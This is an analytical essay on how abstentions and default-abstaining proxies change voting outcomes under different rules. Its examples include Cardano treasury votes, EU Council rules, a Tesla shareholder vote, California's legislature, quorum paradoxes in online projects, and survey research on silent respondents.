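Hard forks, which are software upgrades that break compatibility with the old version, have a separate rule. Stake pool operators must install these upgrades, so their approval matters more than usual. On other questions where pools vote, an operator can default to Abstain and have their stake left out of the total. For a hard fork, CIP-1694 measures the pools' yes votes against the stake held by all pools, so defaulting to Abstain no longer makes the threshold easier to reach. The designers did not want a minority of operators to start an upgrade that most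 of the network might not be running, although they were willing to let a minority of token holders spend treasury money.

The difference between abstaining and not voting can decide a request. When the developers of GovTool, a set of voting tools, asked for maintenance money, CardanoCube recorded 2.79 billion ada in favour and 2.19 billion counted against, including 1.31 billion from representatives who hadn't voted. The yes share was 56%, well short of the threshold. If those representatives had all voted "abstain", the yes share would have been about 76%.

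### A near miss in 2026

The vote on the next year's conference was much closer. The Cardano Foundation, a Swiss non-profit that coordinates work on the blockchain, asked for 7.8 million ada to hold the 2026 summit in Singapore. Crypto Valley Journal's *Cardano Summit vote fails* reports that 135 representatives voted for it, 61 voted against and 24 abstained. Votes are weighted by ada, and the proposal failed with 65.21% in favour, so the Foundation cancelled the event.

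The CardanoCube tally shows many ways the result could have been different. It counted 2.76 billion ada as yes and 1.47 billion as no, and the no total included 529 million ada that hadn't voted. It left out 1.57 billion ada in cast abstentions, which was more than the no total.

| Change to the recorded votes | Yes share | Reaches 67%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | No |
| The 529 million that didn't vote abstains | 75% | Yes |
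| About 230 million of the cast abstentions become yes votes | 67% | Yes |
| Cast abstentions stay in the total | 48% | No |

The summit proposal would have passed if about 112 million of the unvoted ada had been cast as abstentions, without anyone changing their mind in its favour. The same can happen in the running example if the organisation adopts Cardano's threshold. With 24 members for and 16 against, support is 60% and the proposal fails. If five of the opponents abstain instead, support rises to 69% and it passes with the same 24 yes votes.

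The Foundation, itself a representative, also abstained. According to The Block's *Cardano Foundation cancels 2026 summit after treasury funding vote falls just short*, it said it wanted to avoid directing the outcome. It had a good reason to abstain, since it was asking for the money, but its chief executive publicly urged other representatives to vote yes in the hours before voting closed.

Live Bitcoin News wrote in *cardano foundation abstains from live cardano summit 2026 funding votes* (2026) that an abstention leaves the final decision to others and that the Foundation's abstention "does not decide the result". Nobody could have known that before the count. The request fell short by about 230 million ada in yes votes. If the Foundation held less than this, its abstention made no difference, but if it held more, its yes vote would have passed the request, and abstaining had the same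 result as voting no.

### Two representatives adopt a policy of abstaining

In late October 2026 Yoroi, a wallet for storing ada, was Cardano's second largest representative, and EMURGO, Cardano's commercial arm, was the eighth. Together they held about 601 million ada. DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November* reports that both had announced their departure and would abstain on most treasury requests until they left.

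Yoroi thought it inappropriate to burden the treasury with "discretionary commitments that outlive our active term". Both kept an exception for requests of extraordinary and immediate strategic necessity. In the same epoch they abstained on AURORA, a project to bring credit markets to Cardano, and voted yes on 9.6 million ada for a system to manage police evidence.

The two representatives were worried about committing the treasury after they leave, much as a caretaker government declines to sign long contracts, but on Cardano their abstention makes it easier for everyone else to commit it. Leaving their 601 million ada out of the total reduces the yes votes that a request needs by about 400 million. On the lower estimate of active stake, the requirement falls from 3.22 billion ada to 2.82 billion, or from 20% of delegated ada to under 18%. If they had ignored the requests instead, their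 ada would have counted as no votes while they remained active.

Voting no would also have had a drawback, because it would have opposed projects that Yoroi and EMURGO might have thought worthwhile. Their exception also kept them involved in treasury decisions, since they still had to judge which requests were important enough to support, and they voted for one of the two.

EMURGO asked its delegators to find another representative before it left. Its delegated power fell by about 90 million ada between epochs 662 and 667, so some delegators may already have switched, though the totals don't show where any of them went. People who don't move their delegation before their representative retires are left out of the count on every question, even though they never chose Abstain.

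### The case for choosing Abstain

DRepTalk's *What the default delegation options do* calls the standing Abstain option "the honest choice if you do not want to influence outcomes" and says that ada delegated to it neither helps a proposal reach its threshold nor blocks it. But the page later says that ada in Abstain shrinks the pool that a treasury request needs a share of, which changes how much support the request needs to pass.

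These claims are compatible if the comparison is with not delegating at all. Ada that nobody has delegated is already outside the total, so if its holder chooses Abstain to release her rewards, neither the total nor any result changes. The other choices would all affect the count, so Abstain suits a holder who really wants to stay out. No Confidence counts as a vote against nearly everything, and a representative will vote on questions where the holder has no view.

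Cardano's figures offer some support for this defence. In November 2025, a CardanoCube tally showed 7.9 billion ada in Abstain, or 58% of the total. A year later, Abstain held about 2.5 billion more, but representatives' holdings had fallen only from about 5.6 billion to 5.4 billion. Most of the growth probably came from ada that wasn't taking part before, although net figures can hide movement in both directions. If so, the number of yes votes needed to spend treasury money has hardly changed. It has fallen as a share of delegated ada largely because more ada is now delegated.

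We can't tell from the figures how many holders chose Abstain because they wanted to stay out of voting, and how many chose it as the quickest way to get their rewards. In its guide to the Yoroi wallet, EMURGO (2025) describes Abstain as removing ada from any on-chain voting "until you decide otherwise". That is accurate, but it doesn't mention that other people's votes will then count for more. A holder with no opinion may not care, but one who would object to a particular treasury payment has given up her chance to oppose it, possibly without realising.

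The defence also applies less easily to representatives than to holders. A holder who moves undelegated ada into Abstain doesn't change the total. A representative's ada is already in the total because its holders chose someone to vote with it, so each abstention removes that ada and makes the threshold easier to reach. A proxy that abstains for a silent principal is in the same position as the representative if the principal appointed it so that her vote would count.

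## When an abstention counts as a no, and when it helps a proposal pass

When a Cardano representative abstains, the ada delegated to them is left out of the total, so a proposal needs fewer yes votes to pass. Many other organisations keep abstainers in the total, so an abstention makes a proposal harder to pass.

Let *Y*, *N* and *A* be the numbers of members who vote yes, vote no and abstain, and let *Z* be the number who stay away. Three common majority rules set different conditions for passing:

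- A votes-cast majority needs *Y* > *N*.
- A majority of those present needs *Y* > *N* + *A*.
- An absolute majority, meaning more than half of all members, needs *Y* > *N* + *A* + *Z*.

In the last two conditions *A* sits beside *N*, so one more abstention has exactly the same effect as one more no. The running example comes out like this, with the forty specified members voting 24 to 16 throughout:

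| What the sixty proxies do | Votes-cast majority | Majority of those present | Absolute majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn up and abstain | Passes, 24 to 16 | Fails, 24 of 100 | Fails, 24 of 100 |
| Stay away | Passes, 24 to 16 | Passes, 24 of 40 | Fails, 24 of 100 |

If a proposal needs a majority of those present, the sixty proxies defeat it by attending and abstaining but let it pass by staying away, even if their reasons are the same in both cases. A proxy that wants to leave the decision to others therefore has to check the voting rule first, and under an absolute majority it has no way to leave the decision to them.

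The absolute majority rule happens to give the result that the hundred members wanted, since the proposal would have failed 46 to 54 if everyone had voted. But if the silent members had split 38 for and 22 against, the organisation would have favoured the proposal 62 to 38, and it would still have failed with 24 yes votes. With abstention as the default, nothing could pass until more members left instructions, because the forty members who left instructions can't produce 51 yes votes even if they all agree.

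The bias formula changes too. When abstentions drop out of the count, the bias is *s* × (*p* − *q*), which can favour either side. When they count against the proposal, the yes share is only (1 − *s*)*p*, and the bias is −*s* × *q*, which can never help a proposal. In the running example, this bias lowers the yes share by 22 percentage points (0.6 × 0.367), from 46% to 24%. The 22 silent members who would have said yes have proxies that effectively vote against them, while the 38 who would have said no lose nothing.

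Under an absolute majority, an abstaining proxy also can't claim, as it could under a votes-cast majority, that it couldn't tell which side it was helping. When a proposal needs 51 of 100 possible votes, the proxy's vote decides the outcome only if exactly 50 others have voted yes, and abstaining then always defeats the proposal.

### Abstention as a third kind of vote

For a long time, theorists who measured voting power used a model without abstentions. In this model, called a simple voting game, each voter chooses yes or no, and the rule assigns an outcome to every way of dividing the voters into those two groups. *Ternary Voting Games* (Machover and Felsenthal, 1997) added a third group for abstainers. Any simple voting game can be rewritten as a ternary one, but some ternary games can't be rewritten as simple ones, because a model with two options can't represent a rule under which abstaining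 differs from voting no.

The older model seems to have affected how scholars read real rulebooks. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, found that the voting-power literature misdescribed the rules of the US Congress and the UN Security Council as if neither treated abstention as a separate option. In the Security Council, a resolution on a matter of substance needs nine yes votes out of 15, and a no from any of the five permanent members vetoes it. A permanent member that abstains doesn't add to the nine, but it doesn't veto the resolution either. So abstaining has the same effect as voting no for the ten elected members, but is a far weaker form of opposition for the permanent five.

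Theorists also have to decide whether absence is a form of abstention. Machover treats it as one in *Response to Braham and Steffen*. He calls it abstention by default, to distinguish it from the active abstention of a voter who declares "I abstain". Under most rules that recognise abstention, both kinds affect the tally in the same way, but normally only active abstention counts towards a legislature's quorum.

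Braham and Steffen model a voter who first decides whether to take part and only then picks a side. That suits absence better than active abstention, which Machover and Felsenthal treat as an option on the same level as yes and no. Machover considers both models legitimate and adds that there could be more than three options, ranging from total support to total opposition. Freixas and Zwicker were then working on that extension.

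Calculating a voter's power requires knowing how often people abstain, but neither model provides a good estimate. Machover and Felsenthal gave yes, no and abstain a probability of one third each. Machover concedes that a third seems unrealistically high for abstention, and that the choice has only a formal mathematical justification. Someone who runs proxies that abstain by default doesn't have to guess, because she can count the clients who left no instructions.

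### Fourteen governments in favour and none against

In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws, the effect of an abstention depends on the voting rule. Most laws need a qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to the Council's *Qualified majority* page, an abstention under this rule counts as a vote against.

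Article 238 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) provides that abstentions by members "present in person or represented" don't prevent the Council from adopting an act that requires unanimity. But the same article defines a simple majority as a majority of all the Council's members, so 14 governments have to vote yes however many attend.

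Now suppose 14 governments vote yes, 13 abstain and nobody votes no.

| Rule | What the proposal needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes votes from 14 members | Passes |
| Qualified majority | Yes votes from 15 members with 65% of the population | Fails |
| Unanimity | No votes against | Passes |

The proposal passes under unanimity, which sounds like the harder rule to satisfy, but fails under a qualified majority, the rule the Council normally uses. Unanimity applies to matters that governments consider sensitive, including EU membership, the EU's finances and indirect taxation, according to the Council of the European Union. On these matters, a government can abstain to withhold its support without stopping the other 26. Under a qualified majority, an abstention counts against the proposal, so a minister who is told to abstain because her government is undecided will strengthen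 the opposition.

Besides removing a yes vote, an abstention can complete a blocking minority, which needs at least four member states. If only three governments oppose a law, it passes even if they represent 40% of the EU's population. If a fourth abstains, the minority has four states, so the population test applies again and the law fails.

Abstaining also differs from having no vote. Some states have opted out of areas such as the euro, and when the Council votes on those matters, it calculates the thresholds from the participating states only. If seven states had an opt-out, 11 of the other 20 could form a qualified majority, provided they represented enough of the participating population. If those seven abstained instead, the proposal would still need 15 states in favour.

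### Tesla and the 473 million abstentions

In November 2025, Tesla shareholders voted on a proposal asking the board to authorise an investment in xAI, an AI company founded by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025), citing Tesla's regulatory filing, reports 1.06 billion votes for the proposal, 916.3 million against and more than 473 million abstentions. Tesla's bylaws treat abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed.

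The proposal received 53.6% of the vote if abstentions are excluded and 43.3% if they are counted. Both figures are used to describe the same vote. PRI's *Board Authorization of an Investment in xAI at Tesla Motors*, an entry in a database for investors, reports "53.61% votes in favour", which anyone who hadn't read the bylaws would take to mean that the proposal passed.

The abstaining shares could have changed the outcome. The proposal was about 165 million yes votes short, so it would have passed if about 35% of the abstaining shares had supported it. It would also have passed with no more yes votes if about 330 million of the abstaining shares had been absent from the meeting. Staying absent was hardly practical for a shareholder who cared about the rest of the agenda, because voting on any other item would have made the shares count as present.

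The vote totals don't show why holders abstained. Bloomberg Law noted that there were more than twice as many abstainers as on any other proposal that year, so something about this question seems to have made holders reluctant to choose. Some may have known the bylaws and abstained as a polite way of saying no. Others may have thought the board should decide, in which case counting them as opponents misinterprets their votes.

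The vote was advisory, and the investment went ahead anyway. Tesla agreed on 16 January 2026 to buy about $2 billion of xAI shares, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026). Meanwhile, shareholders were suing Musk for founding xAI. The board could have cited the lead of yes votes over no votes as evidence of shareholder support, and its critics could have replied that the proposal had failed.

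### The soft no in California

Some voters abstain because they know it counts as a no. A bill in the California Legislature needs yes votes from a majority of all members of the chamber, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The state's public website marks both a deliberate refusal to vote and an absence due to illness as "NVR", for "no vote recorded".

Of the 2,403 bills that died in the two-year session ending in 2024, 25 failed because a majority voted no and 27 because a majority didn't vote, according to CalMatters (2024), a news organisation that tracks every vote in the California Legislature. In *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting*, CalMatters found at least 22 more in 2025, on subjects including criminal sentences, bear hunting and housing permits. The average Democrat cast fewer than nine no votes that year, in about 2,200 opportunities, and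 missed close to 100 votes.

Assemblymember Tom Lackey was one of nine Republicans who didn't vote on a bill about reparations for slavery. He said he hadn't wanted to appear insensitive to Black members of his community, and that not voting was a more polite way to oppose the bill. "And sometimes a soft 'no' is called for," he said. Former lawmakers and others who know the Capitol say a public no can annoy the bill's author and invite retaliation. Some members criticise a bill at length in committee and then don't vote on it, according to CalMatters (2024).

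Not every missing vote should be read this way. CalMatters (2024) reported that Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes missed 1,647 of 2,510 votes in 2024, and that her staff attributed most of them to a death in her family and an illness. Her absences counted against those bills whether or not she liked them. Jasmeet Bains, another Democrat, says she usually withholds her vote when she isn't comfortable with a bill but thinks its author might still fix it. On the website, her missing votes look the same as Lackey's or Cervantes's. Hawaii avoids part of the problem by leaving absent lawmakers out of the count.

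Twenty-seven bills is also a small share of 2,403. More than a thousand died on the appropriations committees' "suspense file", and 668 never got a hearing. But the small number may understate how much missing votes matter, because bills can also fail for lack of support before any vote is held. Some authors withdraw bills after learning privately that they lack the votes, and some Assembly speakers have refused to bring a bill to the floor until its author could show that it would pass.

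Two centuries ago, in a passage that Machover quotes, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed remedying this with a third list for "neuters" beside the lists of ayes and noes. He argued that a member who doesn't vote can escape notice or make excuses, while one who puts his name on the neutral list has to answer for it. Lackey and his fellow Republican Carl DeMaio told CalMatters that they would like a similar option, to vote "present" as members of Congress can. A third button would help voters tell an abstention from an absence, but pressing it would still count as a no as long as bills needed a majority of all members.

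### Quorums

So far, abstentions have either not been counted or worked against the proposal. But when a vote requires a quorum, an abstention can cause the proposal to pass.

A participation quorum is the minimum turnout for a valid vote. Suppose the hundred-member organisation uses a votes-cast majority and requires a turnout of 50. The forty specified members vote 24 to 16 and the sixty proxies abstain. If abstentions don't count as turnout, turnout is 40 and the vote is void. If they do count, turnout is 100 and the proposal passes. Ten abstentions would have been enough to meet the quorum. Although no proxy voted yes or no, the result depends entirely on whether the rules treat abstainers as having taken part.

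This is also where staying out can have a different result from either of the votes a proxy could have cast. Say 49 members have voted, 30 for and 19 against, and the quorum is 50:

| What the last member does | Yes | No | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes yes | 31 | 19 | 50 | Passes |
| Votes no | 30 | 20 | 50 | Passes |
| Stays away | 30 | 19 | 49 | Void |
| Abstains, if abstentions count as turnout | 30 | 19 | 50 | Passes |

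If she opposes the proposal, voting no would let it pass, because her vote can't close a gap of eleven but does supply the missing member of the quorum. Theorists call it a "no-show paradox" when a voter gets a better result by staying home than by voting for what she wants. A proxy with a clear instruction to vote no would obey it and bring about the result its principal was trying to prevent.

An approval quorum instead requires a minimum number of yes votes, set as a share of all members, on top of the ordinary majority. The 24 yes votes in the running example meet a quorum of 20% but fall one short of 25%. Abstaining and staying away have the same effect, because neither adds a yes vote. A no vote can't help a proposal reach the quorum either, so the last member in the table could safely vote no. An approval quorum of more than half of all members is the same as an absolute majority requirement.

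### Staying at home to win

Once opponents notice that their no votes help a proposal reach its quorum, they have a reason to stop voting. For example, 35 of the hundred members might be willing to vote for a proposal and 20 against it, with a quorum of 50. If they all vote, turnout is 55 and the proposal passes. If six opponents stay at home, turnout is 49 and the vote is void, despite the 35 votes in favour. If all 20 opponents stay at home, the rule meant to guarantee a turnout of 50 has reduced it from 55 to 35, and turnout may drop further when supporters realise that they can't reach 50 by themselves.

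The tactic isn't always safe. If all the opponents stay home, the supporters must meet the quorum alone, so the participation quorum becomes an approval quorum of the same size. If the quorum is 25 and 40 opponents stay home, 30 supporters can pass a proposal that would have lost 40 to 30 had the opponents voted. But if the quorum is more than half the membership, staying away can't hurt the opponents as a group. Supporters who can meet that quorum alone are a majority of the members, so they would win even if every opponent voted no.

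Several formal models reach similar conclusions. Côrte-Real and Pereira (2004), in *The Voter Who Wasn't There*, compare referendum rules by the principles each satisfies. They don't distinguish abstention from staying at home, and they show that a participation quorum produces the no-show paradox. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, model two opposing groups that decide how hard to work to get their supporters to vote. They find that a quorum can lower turnout so much that expected turnout would exceed the required level only if there were no requirement, as happened with the 55 voters above. They also find that a participation quorum doesn't necessarily favour the status quo.

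These are models, and real voters may be less calculating. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, therefore looked at every referendum held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that then made up the EU. Their model predicts that opponents who expect to lose will stay away. They found that participation quorums were associated with abstention rates more than ten percentage points higher. Countries don't adopt quorums at random, so other differences between them may explain some of that gap, but it is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

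Maniquet and Morelli (2015) argue in *Approval Quorums Dominate Participation Quorums* that an approval quorum is better than a participation quorum. In their model, voters are uncertain about the size of the electorate. They show that a participation quorum can keep the status quo when the designer of the rule would have preferred reform, and can also let a reform pass when the designer would have preferred the status quo. An approval quorum avoids both mistakes. Herrera and Mattozzi, by contrast, find the two kinds of quorum essentially equivalent. The difference matters most when opponents might misjudge their numbers. If opponents always knew that staying at home would work, only supporters would vote, so counting voters would give the same result as counting yes votes.

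Italy held a vote of this kind on 8 and 9 June 2025, with four questions on labour law and one on cutting the residence requirement for citizenship from ten years to five. The results would be valid only if more than half of eligible voters took part, and only about 30% did. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, who opposed the proposals, went to her polling station but declined to take the ballot papers. Casting blank ballots would have added to turnout, so refusing the papers let her appear at the polls without helping the other side reach the quorum.

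Nearly nine in ten of those who voted supported the labour proposals and about 65% supported the citizenship one, but these supporters made up only about 26% and 20% of the electorate. The lower support for the citizenship proposal suggests that many people who disliked it ignored the boycott and voted no. It's hard to say how much the boycott mattered. Turnout in Italy's 2022 referendums on the justice system was only about 21%, so plenty of people would probably have stayed at home in 2025 anyway.

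If a large block of proxies abstains by default in a vote like this, that default settles whether the vote is valid before anyone has considered the proposal. If abstentions count as turnout, the sixty proxies in the running example meet the quorum of 50 by themselves, and a boycott by the 16 opponents only changes the tally to 24 to 0. If abstentions don't count, the other forty members can't reach 50, and every vote is void.

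### What online organisations do with abstentions

Abstentions and uninstructed broker votes both help company meetings reach a quorum. Online organisations face a similar shortage of voters and have handled it in several ways, sometimes after long arguments about what a neutral vote is for.

OpenWrt, a volunteer project that makes router software, debated new voting rules in October 2025 because inactive voters were making its quorum hard to reach. One contributor, David Woodhouse, wanted a neutral vote to count towards the quorum without affecting the balance of yes and no. He wrote that a motion shouldn't pass just because someone proposed it during the holidays and only two people saw it. His example in *Update OpenWrt rules* (Woodhouse, 2025) has 20 active voters, of whom six have voted yes and three no. In this example, he doesn't care about the outcome but casts a neutral vote to show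 that he has been paying attention.

Nine voters are one short of the 50% quorum, so his neutral vote makes the motion pass, just as a yes would have. Imre Kaloz, who opposed the change, complained that it used neutral votes in favour of proposals and penalised people who preferred not to vote. Woodhouse replied that neutral votes aren't in favour and "only count toward the quorum". That is true of the tally, but anyone who wanted this motion to fail would rather he had not voted at all.

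Kaloz suggested instead that a motion should need two-thirds of active votes, or more than half of everyone with voting rights. Woodhouse asked how a neutral vote would then differ from a no. It wouldn't, if it counts as an active vote. Six yes votes out of nine are exactly two-thirds, but a neutral vote makes it six out of ten, so the motion fails. Under the other proposal, the same neutral vote would make the motion pass.

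Woodhouse also described a neutral vote as half in support and half against, with the halves balancing out, but they balance only if the threshold is one half. If the neutral voter counts as half a yes, the count moves from 6 out of 9 to 6.5 out of 10, or 65%, which is below two-thirds. In general, a vote has no effect on the result only if it is split in the same proportion as the threshold, so under a two-thirds rule a neutral vote would have to count as two-thirds of a yes.

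The same arithmetic applies to people who split their votes because they can't abstain. On the Internet Computer, a blockchain, holders could vote only yes or no, and had to vote to collect full rewards. *Proposal to Introduce the Right to Actively Abstain in NNS and SNS* called for a third option with the same rewards. A member of one project replied that its alternative would be to split its voting power evenly between yes and no, to earn its rewards without influencing the vote. That works if a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast, but not if it needs a majority of all possible votes, because half of the split votes are extra yes votes. For example, a project with ten votes could lift a proposal from 48 out of 100 to 53.

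Other participants thought people were already using "no" to mean "not yet". One guessed that 15% to 20% of the votes to reject some closely contested proposals came from people who would have abstained if they could. He offered no data, but that share would be enough to change a near-even result. With only yes and no to choose from, the proposal's own author asked DFINITY to vote no if it disagreed or if it was too busy.

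Cosmos, a network of linked blockchains, counts abstentions towards the quorum. The validators who run each blockchain also vote on behalf of anyone who has staked tokens with them and hasn't voted personally. Some validators wanted to abstain for legal reasons, but one poster in *Modify abstain so that it does not count toward quorum*, a forum thread about changing the rule, objected that abstaining didn't meet this need because "abstention does affect outcomes in our current system". A validator whose lawyers have told it not to influence a vote might have to skip the vote instead.

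An abstention helps proposals most directly in Governor, OpenZeppelin's widely used voting program for DAOs. Under its standard counting method, yes votes and abstentions count towards the quorum, but no votes don't. A proposal that meets the quorum passes if it has more yes votes than no votes. Suppose the quorum is 50 and all but one member have voted, with 49 in favour and 20 against. If the last member abstains, the quorum count reaches 50 and the proposal passes, just as it would with a yes vote. If that member votes no or doesn't vote, the count stays at 49 and the proposal fails.

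This method removes the no-show paradox, since a no vote can never help a proposal reach the quorum. It also makes abstaining a poor choice for anyone who wants the proposal to fail, because abstentions count toward the quorum. In the running example, the 24 yes votes fall short of the 50 needed, but the 60 abstentions raise the count to 84 and the proposal passes, although 38 of those 60 principals would have voted against it.

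Under PHP's draft policy, an abstention has the same effect as not voting. That could change, because the draft lists a quorum as something to consider in future. If the project adopts one and counts abstentions towards it, developers used to pressing "Abstain" when they don't mind either way will start helping proposals to pass.

### One abstention under each rule

The table uses *Y*, *N*, *A* and *Z* as before, and *Q* is the quorum. Every quorum rule in the table also requires a majority of votes cast. The last two columns compare an abstention with the two alternatives it most often replaces.

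| Rule | Passes when | Abstaining instead of staying away | Abstaining instead of voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes-cast majority | *Y* > *N* | No difference | Helps the proposal |
| Majority of those present | *Y* > *N* + *A* | Hurts the proposal | No difference |
| Absolute majority | *Y* > *N* + *A* + *Z* | No difference | No difference |
| EU qualified majority | 15 of 27 states with 65% of the population vote yes | Hurts the proposal, compared with an opt-out | No difference |
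| EU unanimity | No member votes against | The treaty protects only abstainers who are present or represented | Lets the proposal pass |
| Participation quorum, abstentions count | *Y* > *N* and *Y* + *N* + *A* ≥ *Q* | Can help by meeting the quorum | Helps the proposal |
| Participation quorum, abstentions don't count | *Y* > *N* and *Y* + *N* ≥ *Q* | No difference | Helps in the tally, but can void the vote |
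| Approval quorum | *Y* > *N* and *Y* ≥ *Q* | No difference | Helps the proposal |
| OpenZeppelin's Governor, standard counting | *Y* > *N* and *Y* + *A* ≥ *Q* | Can help by meeting the quorum | Helps in the tally, and can meet the quorum |

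## Who goes unrepresented when proxies abstain for lack of instructions

A statistician would treat the sixty silent members' views as missing data. Every member has a view or would form one if asked, but the organisation has recorded only forty. The bias from abstention depends on how far the silent members differ from the others, so it matters why their views are missing.

### Two ways for a preference to go missing

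Preferences are *missing at random* if the silent people think the same as the people who answered and who share their recorded characteristics. The name is misleading, because the silent people needn't be a random selection. Suppose the organisation knows when each member joined:

| | Left instructions | Left none, but would say if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing members (40) | 21 yes, 9 no | 7 yes, 3 no |
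| Newer members (60) | 3 yes, 7 no | 15 yes, 35 no |

In the running example, long-standing members favour the proposal by 70% to 30% whether or not they left instructions, and newer members oppose it by the same margin. Newer members are less likely to leave instructions, perhaps because nobody showed them how. A pollster with these records could correct for this by counting each newer member who left instructions six times and each long-standing member who did so one and a third times. That gives 21 × 4/3 + 3 × 6 = 46 yes votes, which is the correct total.

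Preferences are *missing not at random* if silence depends on the preference itself, even among people with the same recorded characteristics. Perhaps the member who made the proposal is popular, and opponents don't like to put their opposition in writing. Then 24 of the 46 supporters leave instructions, but only 16 of the 54 opponents do, and the date of joining doesn't affect who does. Weighting by that date leaves the yes share at 60%. Making the organisation larger doesn't help either, because opponents still hold back at the same rate. The tally is 24 to 16 in both cases, so we can't tell from it which case applies.

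Unlike a poll, though, a vote count can't be corrected by counting each newer member's vote six times, so the result is 14 points off in both cases. The difference between the cases still matters to the proxies' operator. In the first case, it could work out from its own records which way its silent clients lean, but in the second it would need outside evidence.

### "Don't know" answers that conceal a view

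Pollsters, like proxies, have long dealt with people who don't say what they want, because many respondents answer "don't know". Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, examined a 1992 survey asking Americans whether the federal government should make sure that black and white pupils were educated together. Interviewers first asked people whether they had been concerned enough about the question to favour one side. Of those asked, 35.3% gave no view, and 49.4% of the rest supported government action. Berinsky suspected that some opponents had claimed to have no opinion for fear of sounding racist, whatever their actual reasons for opposing it.

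To test this, he fitted two equations together to data on 1,915 people, one predicting whether a person would give an opinion and the other predicting what the opinion would be. He then estimated the correlation between the unmeasured influences on the two. It was 0.75, with a standard error of 0.22, so after allowing for everything the survey measured, people who were more willing to answer were also more likely to support integration. Once he corrected for this, estimated support fell from 49.4% to 35.9%.

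By the bias formula, a drop that large means only about 11% of the silent people supported government action. That is a startling estimate to get from a statistical model, since none of those people said what they thought. The model also requires a variable that affects whether people answer but not what they think. Berinsky relied partly on how much people knew about politics and how often they discussed it, which could easily affect both.

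Berinsky therefore tested the method on an election whose result was known. In the week before New York's 1989 mayoral election, a poll gave David Dinkins, the black candidate, 56.4% of the two-party vote, with 14% of voters undecided. Dinkins got 51.2%. Berinsky's model predicted 55.3% without the correction and 51.8% with it. Older and Jewish voters were less likely than others to name a candidate, and the undecided group included many supporters of Dinkins's white opponent, Rudolph Giuliani. This is only one election, but the corrected prediction was within 0.6 percentage points of the result.

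In the article *Silent Voices* (2002), Berinsky argues that the natural supporters of welfare programmes, who are poorer people and people who believe in political equality, find it harder to form coherent and consistent opinions on welfare policy. They have fewer of the resources that help people take part in politics, and the political culture around welfare puts them at a further disadvantage. A poll that drops its "don't know" answers therefore understates support for welfare programmes. Berinsky calls the loss of these preferences "exclusion bias" in his 2004 book, also called *Silent Voices*.

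An operator therefore can't measure its silent clients' political leaning once and apply the same correction to every issue. If it found that silent people are more conservative than the rest on school integration, and then adjusted a vote on welfare in the same direction, it would make the error worse.

Some topics may need no correction. US commercial phone polls now have response rates of only about 6% to 8%, and respondents are unusually engaged in politics. Amnon Cavari told the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that these polls therefore exaggerate polarisation on the economy, energy and immigration and understate it on foreign affairs. He found no effect on civil rights or social welfare. His findings concern polarisation rather than overall support, so they don't contradict Berinsky, but they are a reason not to assume that silence distorts every measure of opinion.

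### Silence and income

*Income inequality and opinion expression gap in the American public* (Yildirim and Bulut, 2022) pools 596 surveys of nearly 700,000 Americans over 55 years and finds that less affluent people more often say "don't know" when asked to name the most important problem facing the country. According to an LSE article (2023) on the same question, "don't know" and "no opinion" made up roughly 11% of all answers over sixty years, compared with 3.5% for health care and 3.8% for civil rights.

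Anyone with a worry about the country can answer this question without technical knowledge, and poorer people presumably have as many worries as richer ones. In *The Willingness to State an Opinion*, Laurison (2015) draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu for an explanation, arguing that income affects whether people feel entitled to have political opinions at all. A sign-up form that asks a new client to describe her philosophy of corporate governance could put off the people who don't feel entitled to have one.

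A pollster who has recorded people's incomes can partly correct for this gap, but a voting proxy often won't know what its principal earns.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, found that offering a "don't know" option changes survey results mainly for people with little political information and on issues that get little attention. Company ballots and treasury requests are mostly about such low-attention issues, so a proxy that lets its clients skip questions should expect the same effect.

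### The bottom of a long ballot

A California voter who gives up before "Superior Court Judge, Office No. 39" might have had an opinion on that judge if the office had been first on the ballot. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) separates tiredness from lack of interest by comparing voters who see the same contest at different positions on the ballot. The position depends on how many local contests each voter's area has, so voters don't choose it.

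Voters who had made more decisions before reaching a contest were more likely to leave it blank or use a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without fatigue from earlier decisions, abstentions would have fallen by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

Blank votes probably account for little of the second number. *The effects of choice context on decision-making*, which uses the same design, found that moving a proposition ten places down the ballot adds 0.7 percentage points of blanks and 1.3 points of no votes. If both are shares of all ballots, yes votes fall by 2 points and the yes side's lead shrinks by 3.3. If the extra blanks came from both sides in proportion to their support, they would hardly change the lead, and most of the drop in the lead would come from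 tired people who voted no.

Fatigue leads people to skip questions regardless of how much they care about the issue, so a proxy's operator shouldn't read blanks at the end of a long questionnaire as a lack of interest. But a principal who has to answer forty questions may start saying no just to get to the end. Her proxy would then have a clear instruction that doesn't reflect her opinion, which may be worse than having none.

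### What happens when non-voters vote

Compulsory voting comes closest to showing how nonvoters would vote. *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler, 2013) uses data on state assembly elections to study Australia's adoption of compulsory voting. The law brought new working-class voters to the polls, and both election results and public policy changed significantly. Fowler's doctoral thesis adds three tests from the United States. In each, marginal voters, who vote only under some conditions, were significantly more likely than regular voters to support the Democratic Party.

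Other economists who have studied the question doubt that this is a general rule. In the World Economic Forum's *The impact of compulsory voting on turnout and policy* (2016), they accept that compulsory voting raises turnout even when fines are small or rarely enforced, citing evidence from Switzerland, Brazil and Australia. But they see no reason to assume in advance that people who vote to avoid a fine want different things from people who would have voted anyway. If the two groups want the same things, higher turnout changes neither who wins nor what governments do.

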